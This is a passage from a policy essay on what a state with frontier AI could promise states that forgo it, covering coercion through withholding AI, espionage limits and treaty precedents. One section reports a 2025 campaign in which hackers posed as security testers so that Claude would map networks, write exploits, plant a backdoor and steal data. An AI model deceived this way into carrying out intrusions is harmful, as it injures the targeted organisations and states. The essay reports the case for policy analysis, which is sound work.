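> The assurer shall not mislead the recipient's voters about how, when or where to vote. It shall not use AI to address the recipient's public or officials under an invented or stolen identity, or try to influence them by passing off fabricated recordings of real people as genuine. It shall not secretly direct how any AI service answers political questions from the recipient's people.

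Only the rules on identities and AI services mention AI. The other rules don't because a person can do the same harm without it, for example by mimicking a president's voice. The rule on identities is limited to AI because spies have always used false names, and no major power will give that up altogether.

The recipient would often struggle to prove a breach. OpenAI did not attribute either of its October cases to a government agency, although it found signs that the Russian operators were linked to a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence operations. The rule about AI services is easier to check. As Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to show up in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can repeatedly ask it the same questions and look for a change. The recipient could run such tests without frontier AI or the assurer's permission.

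## Economic coercion and the withholding of AI

An assurer can press the recipient to change a policy without deceiving its voters or breaking into its networks. It can hold up the recipient's exports at the border, or switch off the AI services that the recipient's hospitals and banks rely on, and say openly what it wants in return. States routinely put economic pressure on one another, so a promise that covered all of it would forbid ordinary trade policy, but leaving it out entirely would expose the recipient to a kind of pressure that the bargain over frontier AI makes stronger.

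### The EU's definition

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Anti-Coercion Instrument, contains a legal definition of economic coercion that drafters could borrow. Another country engages in economic coercion when it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change, stop or refrain from a particular act, "thereby interfering in the legitimate sovereign choices" of the EU or that state. A measure can be an omission, so failing to renew an export licence can count, as can imposing a tariff. The act that the other country is trying to influence can be as small as an official body expressing an opinion.

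On its own, this definition would cover much of diplomacy. The EU's institutions therefore have to weigh how severe, long and broad the measure is; whether the country behind it makes a habit of such interference; how far the measure intrudes on sovereignty; whether the country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern; and whether it first made a serious attempt to settle the matter. The preamble adds that coercion is unlawful if it seeks something the target has no duty to do under international law and passes a threshold, not given as a number, that depends on its aims and means.

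These tests separate coercion from three things that resemble it. Suppose the assurer's companies sell AI services to the recipient:

| What happens | Is it economic coercion? |
|---|---|
| The assurer threatens to stop the services unless the recipient drops a trade agreement with a rival | Yes, because the recipient is free to choose its trading partners |
| The assurer offers cheaper services if the recipient lowers its tariff on cars | No, this is bargaining, and a recipient that refuses keeps what it had |
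| The assurer stops the services until the recipient closes a secret data centre that breaks their agreement | No, this is a sanction for a breach, because the recipient has a duty to close it |
| A company leaves the recipient's market because it earns more elsewhere | No, this is commerce, and no government has demanded anything |

The second case depends on where the bargaining starts. If the assurer doubles the price and then offers to restore the old price in exchange for a tariff cut, its offer is a threat. With AI, the starting point is hard to establish because companies replace their models every few months. A reasonable starting point is whatever the assurer's other foreign customers can buy.

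The recipient could adopt this definition more easily than the remedy that backs it. The EU's own institutions decide whether coercion has occurred, which normally takes about six months. The EU can then restrict access to its market, one of the world's largest, while most recipients would have no comparable threat to make.

The European Union also considers that customary international law already forbids such coercion. But in 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention. An explicit promise would therefore give the recipient protection that customary law may not.

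### AI as the instrument

"Using AI" for economic coercion can mean either that a government uses AI to help it apply pressure or that it withholds AI itself.

As an example of the first, suppose the assurer's trade ministry gives AI agents its customs records and asks where a small delay would hurt the recipient most. The agents find that the recipient's waterworks all depend on a filter made by one factory in the assurer's territory. Officials then hold up the filters on the pretext of safety checks until the recipient concedes. AI could make this sort of pressure cheaper, more precise and easier to disguise.

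But officials did the coercing, and they could have found the filter themselves with a spreadsheet and more time. A clause limited to acts carried out by AI agents would miss this case, but if it covered any help from AI, it would soon apply to every trade ministry decision. If the parties want to forbid this kind of coercion, they should do so without mentioning AI.

Market manipulation is different because the agents themselves carry out the harmful act. For example, thousands of trading agents might push down the price of the recipient's government bonds by placing orders they intend to cancel. Many financial regulators already punish this, and exchanges record who placed each order, although a government could hide behind shell companies. An honest assurer would give up very little by accepting a ban. An attack that disabled the exchange or a payment system would fall under the clause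 on cyberattack.

### AI as the thing withheld

The assurer could also cut off the recipient's access to models, cloud services or chips, and the harm would come at different speeds. A company that hosts a model can switch it off within hours. Losing a cloud provider also means moving data and software to another, which may take months. An embargo on new chips would do its damage slowly, because the chips the recipient already owns would keep working unless built-in controls let the supplier disable them.

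The argument for covering such cut-offs runs as follows:

1. A state that forgoes frontier AI will come to depend on other countries' AI.
2. That dependence gives the suppliers' governments leverage over it.
3. The bargain closes the usual way out, because the recipient has promised not to build a replacement.
4. A promise that ignores access to AI therefore leaves out a danger that the bargain itself creates.

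The first premise is likely but not certain. The recipient's companies will compete with foreign companies that use the best models. However, many of the recipient's companies might manage with openly published models running on domestic chips, and no foreign government can recall a model that someone has already downloaded. Dependence will be worst where weaker models are not good enough. Cyber defence is the clearest example, because the recipient may have to buy its best defences from the country it fears.

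The leverage a government gains by withholding AI depends on the number of suppliers. If the recipient could switch from American to Chinese models in a week, neither government could demand much. There are fewer alternatives further up the supply chain. Belfield points out that many steps in producing AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government that controls one of the steps in chip production can withhold chips from the recipient no matter where the recipient gets its models.

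The bargain could further reduce the recipient's choice by requiring suppliers to act together. Under the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to each other and normally refuse sales to outsiders. A recipient that left such a treaty to build its own models would lose its supply of the chips it needed to do so.

For the same reason, the third premise separates AI from most other imports. A country worried about its gas supply can build wind farms or a terminal for tankers. With AI, it would normally start training its own models, which the recipient has promised not to do.

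I find no premise here that fails outright.

 The argument is weakest where several independent suppliers compete for the recipient's custom, and strongest where they have agreed to act as one.

### Whether withdrawing a benefit is an attack

An assurer can object that nobody owes the recipient a language model. A state that stops selling AI leaves the other state's port and power grid unchanged. It also sounds odd to call this using AI *against* someone, since a model that a company has switched off is not in use.

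The point about wording is correct, but it does not settle whether the agreement should cover access. Suppose a village fills in its well at a neighbour's request, on the understanding that it can buy the neighbour's water instead. The neighbour later cuts off the supply to win a dispute over grazing. The water belonged to the neighbour, but the village has none because it kept its side of the deal. Access to AI should therefore have its own article rather than be part of the definition of hostile use.

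Nuclear diplomacy offers a partial model. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the NPT's preamble affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all members. The draft AI treaty has a similar line in its preamble about preserving access to the benefits of AI, but neither line obliges any particular country to supply anything.

A harder objection is that suppliers need the threat of withdrawal to enforce the bargain. Belfield's scheme depends on that threat, because access to chips is the reward for compliance. In the draft treaty, members would normally try trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans before resorting to sabotage or military strikes on a country suspected of building superintelligence. An assurer that had promised never to interrupt supply would have only the harsher responses left, which would be worse for the recipient too.

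This rules out a ban on all withdrawals. But to enforce the bargain, the assurer only needs to be able to stop supply when the recipient breaks its limit on AI development, not in disputes over fishing rights or a vote at the United Nations. The EU's distinction between what a state must do and what it may choose separates these cases. The remaining difficulty is who decides whether a breach has occurred, since an assurer that wanted the fishing rights could falsely claim to have found a secret data centre.

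### The American withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order extended to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said this forced it to switch the models off for everyone, so Americans lost access overnight along with foreign users. Both groups kept Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, according to Fortune.

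The order lasted 18 days. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary wrote to tell Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would be available worldwide again the next day, DW reported.

The 18-day interruption probably did little lasting harm, because Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order and few customers can have come to rely on it. An interruption of the same length would be far more serious for a country whose hospitals had used one model for years.

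Under the EU's definition this was apparently not coercion, because the American government is not known to have demanded anything from another country. But outsiders cannot be sure of its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government has not published the order, which Anthropic says cites "national security authorities". A recipient that lost its AI in this way could not tell whether the withdrawal was a safety measure or the first step in a trade dispute, so a promise about the purposes for which AI may be withdrawn needs to include a duty to give reasons.

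Foreign users had some protection in June because the order also hurt American customers, and a government has reason to end such a measure quickly. This protection may not last. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. Once companies have those controls, a government could cut off a single country without affecting its own businesses.

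Governments can also restrict a model before anyone has it. According to DW, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. A clause that mentioned only withdrawal would not cover such restrictions. If the assurer kept supplying old models but refused to sell new ones, the recipient could within a year or two be almost as badly off as if it had suddenly lost access.

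### Remote access and local copies

The assurer could also restrict exports by requiring its companies to get a licence to run an advanced model on computers abroad, while still allowing them to let foreigners use it through a website or an app.

The June order stopped remote access, whereas this rule would control copies that run abroad and leave remote access alone. A copy is safer for the recipient because it keeps working on the recipient's own computers after a quarrel, while a supplier can end remote access at any time. The rule would therefore push some foreign customers towards remote access, whether or not the assurer intended this. An exemption for openly published models would reduce this effect.

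A licensing rule with no demand attached is not coercion under the EU's definition either. But it gives a government a lawful way to refuse supply later, and the government could attach a demand to that refusal.

### The economic clause of the Budapest Memorandum

States have once before paired a promise about economic coercion with one about weapons. In the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994), better known as the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States made six commitments to Ukraine. The fifth repeats their negative nuclear assurance. The third is to refrain from "economic coercion designed to subordinate to their own interest" Ukraine's exercise of its sovereign rights and "thus to secure advantages of any kind". Belarus and Kazakhstan received the same promise in parallel memorandums.

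The Memorandum shows that a state giving up a powerful capability can obtain a clause against economic coercion. But the text doesn't define coercion, set a threshold or explain how anyone would prove what a measure was "designed" to do. If a question arises about any of the commitments, the sixth requires only that the parties consult.

### Russian pressure on Ukraine

In the summer of 2013, Ukraine was preparing to sign an association agreement with the EU, while Russia wanted it to join a Russian-led customs union. The Kyiv Post reported that on 14 August Ukrainian companies began to complain that Russian customs had put the country's exports on a "high-risk" list, which effectively stopped them at the border. An analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment that month put the possible losses at $2 billion to $2.5 billion in the second half of the year and described the trade war as President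 Putin's way of persuading Ukraine to choose Russia. Filatova (2013) reported in The Moscow Times that the Kremlin aide Sergei Glazyev had called Ukraine's plans to sign with the EU "suicidal".

Russian officials gave more ordinary reasons, of a kind that trade ministries everywhere use, often honestly. The head of the consumer protection agency said the checks were about the quality of Ukrainian products, according to the Democratic Initiatives Foundation, a Ukrainian think tank. According to The Moscow Times (2013), Putin argued that EU goods would squeeze Ukrainian products out of their home market, and that Russia and its partners would then have to consider "protective measures".

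The two governments announced on 20 August that the dispute was over, four days after their presidents spoke by telephone. If the Memorandum played any part in ending it, that part was not made public. Ukraine's government postponed the EU agreement that November, and the protests that followed led to the president's removal from office.

The EU's five factors would have helped Ukraine make a case, because the checks were severe and sudden and came just before the signing. Ukraine would still have had to infer the purpose of the checks from circumstances. An assurer that wanted to pressure a recipient through AI could do the same by calling the interruption a safety review while its ambassador mentioned the trade agreement in private.

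### American sanctions on Belarus

Belarus invoked the same clause against the United States. President George W. Bush imposed the first sanctions in 2006, citing an undemocratic election, political repression and corruption, according to VOA. Belarus's ambassador in Washington then accused the United States of breaking its promise. Charter 97's *David Kramer* (2007) quotes a State Department official's reply that American actions were "wholly consistent with our political commitments and our obligations". Belarus's delegation to the OSCE repeated the accusation five years later in its *Statement by the Permanent Delegation of the Republic of Belarus* (2012).

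Part of the dispute was about what the clause meant. In Charter 97's *MFA attacks the USA because of sanctions*, the foreign ministry spokesman Andrei Savinykh claims that the United States had promised not to use economic coercion "in any circumstances". But the clause bans only coercion "designed to subordinate" another state's sovereign rights, a condition Savinykh left out. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on which the clause draws and which the Belarusian Foreign Ministry has also quoted, uses words similar to Savinykh's but includes the same condition.

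Belarus also used the alleged breach as a reason to withhold cooperation on nuclear security. After new sanctions, it dropped a joint project to exchange highly enriched uranium, according to an American embassy statement published by the news site UDF.by. Savinykh said the joint projects would resume if the United States stopped its economic coercion, Charter 97 reported. In Charter 97's *Belarus may waive its non-nuclear status* (2013), a pro-government analyst suggests the country might leave the Memorandum. A vague clause in an AI agreement could similarly let a recipient use another country's sanctions on its police chiefs as an excuse to restart frontier development.

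The EU's definition would probably count the pressure on Ukraine as coercion but not the pressure on Belarus. Ukraine was free to choose its trading partners, while Belarus had accepted human rights duties under international treaties, and the EU lists human rights among the concerns that can justify pressure. This result is sensible, but the EU has itself imposed sanctions on Belarus and so had good reason to write a definition that excludes them.

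Better wording can't restrain a government that is willing to deny what it signed. In 2016 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that the Memorandum contained only one obligation, not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who had helped negotiate it, called this "patently and absurdly false" in a piece for Brookings. Russia had annexed Crimea two years earlier, in breach of the first commitment, which is clearly worded.

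### A clause on access

An article on access could read:

> The assurer shall not cut off, restrict or refuse the recipient's supply of AI models, computing services or chips, or threaten to do so, in order to change a policy that the recipient is free to decide for itself. It shall offer new models to the recipient on the terms it gives other foreign customers. The assurer may suspend supply if the recipient breaks its limit on AI development, but the suspension shall end after thirty days unless a neutral panel confirms the breach. If the assurer withdraws a model for safety or security reasons, it shall explain those reasons to the panel and leave the recipient an earlier model.

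Under this article, the June order would have been lawful in substance, since Opus 4.8 remained available, but the United States would have had to explain it to the panel. Cutting off AI to stop a trade agreement would be a breach. The assurer could still refuse to supply police who used its models to hunt dissidents, because human rights law does not leave states free to do this. A recipient with a record like Belarus's would object, and the assurer should expect to argue about it before signing.

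The assurer gives up a means of pressure it could otherwise use in any dispute, and it may not want a panel to review its national security decisions. Without the panel, the recipient would depend on the assurer's own account of its motives, as Ukraine did in 2013.

The parties could rely less on motives if they arranged a reserve supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, keeps a stock of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere because of exceptional circumstances. An AI equivalent would be a copy of a capable model, with enough chips to run it, in a neutral country that had agreed to keep it running for the recipient during a cut-off. The assurer would worry that someone might steal the copy, or that the recipient might use its answers to train a better model than the agreement allows. The neutral host could limit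 both risks by letting the recipient use the model without handing over the model file, and by watching for the very large numbers of queries that such training requires.

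## Intelligence collection and strategic planning

Spying and planning are the hardest of the six acts to include in an AI non-use assurance. Most governments that can spy on others do, and no general treaty forbids it in peacetime. Planning happens inside the assurer's offices, so the recipient has nothing to complain about until the assurer acts on the plan. The bargain also depends on spying to check whether the recipient has stopped developing frontier AI.

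### Whether peacetime espionage is legal

Almost every country punishes foreign spies under its own criminal law while employing spies abroad. Most international lawyers conclude that international law doesn't prohibit peacetime espionage itself, although it may prohibit some of the methods spies use. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* (2017) takes this position on cyber espionage. For example, a state violates the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations if its agents break into an embassy to copy files, but it can photograph the same building by satellite without violating international law.

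A minority holds that spying on another state's territory is unlawful. The American lawyer Quincy Wright argued in 1962 that a state that sends secret agents into another state violates its duty to respect the other's territorial integrity and political independence. On this view, widespread spying shows only that states often break the rule, since they deny spying instead of claiming a right to do it. In 2024 the African Union, which has 55 member states, took a similar position on hacking, declaring that a state acts unlawfully whenever it enters computer systems on another state's territory without permission.

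The International Court of Justice came close to ruling on intelligence collection between states in a case between Timor-Leste and Australia. Timor-Leste accused Australia of bugging its cabinet office in 2004, while the two countries negotiated over oil and gas in the Timor Sea. Australian agents later seized documents from a lawyer working on Timor-Leste's claim. In 2014 the Court ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers, but Timor-Leste dropped the case before the judges could rule on the seizure.

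The majority view better fits what states do, but the two parties to an AI agreement don't have to settle the argument. Because the law on spying is so permissive, a promise about spying would add more to the recipient's protection than another promise about missiles, and the assurer would give up more by making it.

### Plans that nobody carries out

In the late 1920s, American officers began drawing up War Plan Red, a plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. A few years earlier, Canada had made its own plan for raids into the United States. Neither country attacked, and the American plan stayed secret until 1974, so it is hard to say what injury it had caused Canada.

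A ban on using AI to plan against the recipient would prohibit drafting a modern War Plan Red, but it would also prohibit a trade official from asking an AI system how the recipient might respond to a tariff. To check compliance, the recipient would have to read what the assurer's generals and diplomats ask their models, and no major power would allow that.

The law on aggression offers a narrower rule. Planning a war of aggression has been an international crime since the Nuremberg trials, and it is a crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, but prosecutors at the court must show that the aggression took place. A promise not to use advanced AI against another state could likewise count a plan only as part of the prohibited act it leads to. The state making the promise could still plan freely, but if it closed the other state's port and its files contained an AI-written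 plan for doing so, it would have difficulty claiming that the closure was an accident.

### Why the bargain needs spies

The case for leaving AI-assisted spying out of the promise rests on four premises:

1. The recipient has agreed to forgo frontier AI. This is what the assurer gets in return for its promise.
2. Somebody must check that the recipient keeps its word. If it trained frontier models in secret, it would have both the assurance and the AI.
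3. Checking takes intelligence. Inspectors can visit only the data centres they know about. Western intelligence agencies were watching Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow before Iran told inspectors about it in September 2009.
4. AI does a growing part of intelligence work. To find a hidden data centre, analysts may have to compare years of satellite images with records of electricity use and chip shipments, which is slow to do by hand.

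If all four hold, an assurer that gave up AI-assisted collection would struggle to check the commitment it received in return, and so would have little reason to give the assurance.

The third premise would weaken if chips could reliably report how their owners use them, although smuggled or altered chips would still have to be found. The fourth is partly about cost, since governments found hidden weapons programmes before they had AI. The argument's main limit is its scope, because it justifies spying on the recipient's AI development but does not require the assurer to spy on the rest of the government, for example by reading the finance minister's email.

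Proposals for restraint between rivals also tend to assume more spying. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also proposes that the United States learn as much as possible about AI in China and elsewhere, and expects such intelligence to become more important than reporting on rival militaries. He reasons that governments are less likely to lash out when they know what the other side is building.

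### The satellite precedent

Cold War treaties solved a similar problem by protecting one kind of spying. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and long-range missiles, and to check compliance by "national technical means". The phrase covers satellites and other remote monitoring, such as radars and listening posts. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or obstruct it by deliberate concealment. The treaties never defined the phrase, and the United States did not publicly acknowledge its photographic reconnaissance satellites until 1978.

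Later treaties required states to make satellite monitoring easier. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the roofs of certain missile shelters and display what was inside. The START treaty of 1991 banned most encryption of the signals that missiles send back during test flights.

These clauses protected monitoring for one purpose, and only if it was consistent with international law. A clerk who sold documents from the Soviet defence ministry was still a criminal. An AI agreement could make the same distinction:

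> Each party may use AI to analyse satellite images, public records and other lawfully obtained information to check compliance with this agreement. Neither party shall interfere with this monitoring or conceal AI development from it.

The precedent only partly fits AI. A satellite can count missile silos, but its images of a data centre show only cooling equipment and power lines, not whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or processing bank transactions. The assurer will therefore be tempted to hack into the data centre's network, which would also expose a great deal of information unrelated to AI. A recipient would do better to accept inspections than to sign a clause that permits such hacking.

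### What superior knowledge is worth

The argument for including intelligence collection and strategic planning is that the assurer could otherwise keep every clause on force, cyberattack and trade and still use its AI to gain at the recipient's expense. For example, its AI could read the recipient's cabinet papers before each negotiation, work out the lowest price the recipient would accept, and advise the assurer's diplomats to offer exactly that. If a large AI lead is most useful for understanding and out-planning an opponent, the promise would leave the assurer's main advantage unrestricted.

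The evidence about collection supports this worry. A spy agency can easily steal more data than its analysts have time to read, and AI eases that limit. The Russian-speaking operator that Anthropic described in September 2026 used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The operator's plans or attacks involved more than 20 organisations. The operator took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. A small state can lose its records this way even if it is no one's main enemy.

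### Fearon's limits on prediction

The evidence about planning is weaker. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps expects very advanced AI to improve prediction, which she thinks could reduce misunderstandings between rivals. In the same volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that some things would remain unpredictable even to a superintelligence.

Fearon's simplest case is a general who privately flips a coin to choose between two lines of attack. No AI can know the choice before the general gives the order, because it lacks access to the necessary information. Complexity also limits what an AI can predict. Whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028 depends on a vast number of interactions that nobody can observe, so an AI can't give a definite answer.

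An AI could still offer a probability, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether it was a good one. Weather forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts against the weather, but a government considering a first strike on another's nuclear forces has no such record, and its simulations rest on assumptions that may be wrong. Even good advice depends on the people who carry it out. An AI might design a very good way to use drone swarms, but people in factories and the armed forces would still have to make thousands of small decisions about it, often while disagreeing about what they want.

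Mazarr shares some of these doubts. He lists strategic decision-making among the fields too complex and subject to chance for much greater intelligence to produce correspondingly greater results.

The recipient still has reason to fear an AI that plans better than its own officials, even though these limits prevent it from foreseeing the future. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, in which the cards are random and players can bluff unpredictably. In 2022 Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and betrayal. Both programs learned from many games with fixed rules, but nobody can rehearse a real war that way. Trade talks fall between these games and war because governments hold many of them and can compare the results.

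Fearon's wider argument is also less comforting to a state receiving an AI assurance than to a great power. He thinks a state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities will remain dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI is. That protects North Korea, but most states that might want an assurance have no nuclear weapons.

Several of Fearon's limits come from missing information, some of which spying can supply. Spies can't steal the result of a coin toss that hasn't happened, but they may find a negotiator's lowest acceptable price in a file. Limiting the assurer's collection of the recipient's secrets would therefore also make the assurer's planning less effective. Theft can also leave traces that planning does not, so the recipient should use its bargaining power to seek limits on collection rather than on planning.

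### The espionage campaign of 2025

It can be hard to distinguish collecting intelligence from preparing an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented example, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. It targeted organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. To persuade Claude to help, the hackers posed as employees of cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences.

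People picked the targets, and Claude mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. Claude sometimes made up results, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check them.

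This should count as an act that AI agents carried out, even though people approved the main steps. A reviewer who has ten minutes and a summary written by the same unreliable model has little basis for refusing approval.

Most of the campaign was ordinary spying. But during one database theft, Claude also created a backdoor account that would let the hackers return later. Anthropic found evidence that the group handed lasting access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. It is impossible to tell from a backdoor account alone whether those teams wanted more documents or the ability to shut something down.

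Under the cyberattack clause, whether access counts as a breach depends on its location rather than its purpose. A backdoor in a bank's payment system is a breach, but one in a technology company's research files is not. The clause is harder to apply to suppliers. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in an update to network software from the company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The known purpose was espionage, but the same access could have supported sabotage. The clause would need to cover suppliers whose software runs inside the protected services.

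### The 2015 promise on commercial secrets

A government that won't give up spying altogether may still agree to stop one kind of it. President Obama and President Xi announced the best-known promise of this sort on 25 September 2015. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

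Under the Obama-Xi cyber agreement, whether hacking was allowed depended on its purpose. An agency could steal the design of a jet engine for its air force, but not for a company that sells airliners. *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) notes that both leaders tacitly accepted hacking for national security and that neither explained where national security ended. *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* (The Diplomat, 2018) says the wording exempted a wide range of espionage that the United States wanted to remain free to conduct.

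Obama and Xi described the promise differently. In the transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015), Obama speaks of theft "for commercial advantage", while Xi, through an interpreter, rules out online theft of intellectual property without mentioning its purpose. Taken literally, Xi's version also covers the engine stolen for the air force.

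The documents that Edward Snowden leaked from 2013 showed that American agencies collected intelligence on foreign companies to help their own side in diplomatic and trade negotiations, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global* recounts. A recipient should fear this practice, which the American distinction allowed. The wording of the 2015 U.S.-China deal permits it as long as the aim is to help diplomats and not a company.

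### Whether China kept the promise

Chinese hacking of foreign companies fell. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the security company FireEye, examined 72 groups that the company suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. It counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on networks in the United States. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

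The agreement caused only part of the decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye attributes the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan in the months after the agreement.

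Some of the hacking may have moved elsewhere or become harder to see. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites the security company Kaspersky, which reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* describes how commercial spying passed from the Chinese army to units connected with the Ministry of State Security, which were reportedly much better at hiding it. It concludes that China was clearly or probably breaking its commitments in each of the three countries examined.

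Asked in November 2018 whether China was violating its anti-hacking agreement with the US, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said, "We think they are," but added that attacks had dropped dramatically, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*. The same month, the US Trade Representative said that Chinese cyber theft had grown more frequent and sophisticated since March, as FreightWaves' *USTR* reports. Both statements can be true if hacking fell steeply around 2015 and then began to rise again.

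In *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes*, Priyandita and Hogeveen (2025) write that cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property quadrupled between 2015 and 2023. The US State Department funded their work. Any such count also misses thefts that victims never notice or report. They also find that emerging economies have become more exposed, because countries such as India, Vietnam and Brazil now produce valuable research without protecting it well.

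### Why the distinction wore away

Burke suggests that China may never have meant to keep the promise for long, or that Xi may have regarded it as a personal understanding with Obama, but also blames the missing definition. Much new technology has both civilian and military uses, so Chinese leaders could see stealing it as a matter of national security. During Trump's first term, American officials also began to treat economic security as part of national security, which made the distinction between economic and national security espionage harder to defend.

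Investigators have the same difficulty. FireEye often saw hackers go after information that could serve either purpose, such as navigation technology, and could not classify the theft without knowing who eventually used it. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) observes that these ambiguities made non-compliance hard to establish. The 2015 U.S.–China agreement set up a hotline and twice-yearly ministerial talks, but these handled requests for help with cybercrime and could not rule on a breach. Mussington's *The Missing Compliance Framework in the 2015 U.S.–China Cybersecurity Agreement* (2015) identified this gap within months.

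States adopted the wording faster than they practiced the restraint it called for. China made a similar deal with Britain about a month later, the G20 adopted nearly the same sentence that November, and Australia obtained a parallel commitment in 2017.

AI would make the final user even harder to identify. Suppose the assurer's intelligence service steals a drug company's research and lets a contractor train a model on it for military medicine. The contractor then sells a version of the model to the drug company's competitors. The competitors benefit from the theft even though no official has given a trade secret to a company.

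### A limit on collection

A promise about commercial secrets is still worth having, because it costs an honest assurer little and gives the recipient grounds for complaint in the clearest cases. It should be accompanied by a rule that depends on the target, which the recipient can establish without tracing where the information went:

> The assurer shall not use AI agents to take trade secrets from the recipient's companies for the benefit of other companies. It shall not use AI agents to enter systems that the recipient's government uses to prepare for negotiations with the assurer or to consult its lawyers.

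The second sentence would cover an AI-run version of the spying that Timor-Leste accused Australia of. It would not cover the assurer's human spies, so the recipient would still need locks and encryption. It would also allow AI to analyse what those spies collect. A ban on that analysis would be as hard to check as a ban on planning.

The assurer can object that a government hiding a frontier AI programme would keep the evidence in these systems. The parties could answer this by making the protection conditional on inspections. If the recipient refused to let inspectors into a suspected data centre, it would lose the protection until it let them in.

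## Proposed scopes, from national survival to all hostile acts

Most writers on AI and security start with a war they want to prevent, usually between the United States and China, and ask what a government could promise to make it less likely. Few consider hostile acts one by one. The proposed promises range from letting a rival state survive to staying out of its affairs altogether. Most are meant for nuclear-armed rivals and would often do little for a small state without nuclear weapons.

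### Survival

Patell and Guest propose the narrowest promise. Under what they call restraint, the United States would decide not to pose an existential threat to its adversaries, even if it gained AI that made this easy. They want to rule out "trampling", which means using a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival, most obviously by conquering it. The promise would still allow sanctions, spying, sabotage and limited wars.

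Patell and Guest, following a forthcoming paper by Coates, define a decisive strategic advantage as one that would let a state get its way against everyone indefinitely. Such an advantage is hard to achieve. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept. Destroying 95 of the rival's 100 missiles might not be enough, because the other five could each hit a city. Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to produce such an advantage. Patell and Guest think restraint may be worthwhile anyway, because a government that merely fears being overpowered might attack first.

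The narrow scope follows from their purpose of benefiting the United States. The United States would give up the option of trampling its adversaries and in return face a lower risk of preventive war. They note that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. They also worry that once the United States can bind itself on AI, adversaries might press it for other commitments. They want to limit the demands to reasonable ones, such as respect for sovereignty.

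Sovereignty is a much broader standard than survival. A promise to respect a country's sovereignty rules out trampling it, but also rules out acts that don't threaten its existence, such as shutting down its power grid for two days. The vow Patell and Guest suggest, to use powerful AI only in ways that do not undermine others' sovereignty, would therefore protect a recipient from many acts that their definition of restraint permits. They also suggest writing sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave.

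Another of their options, a policy of no first strike, would protect a small state less. They define a first strike as a pre-emptive attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Read strictly, that definition doesn't cover invading a country that has no serious means of retaliating.

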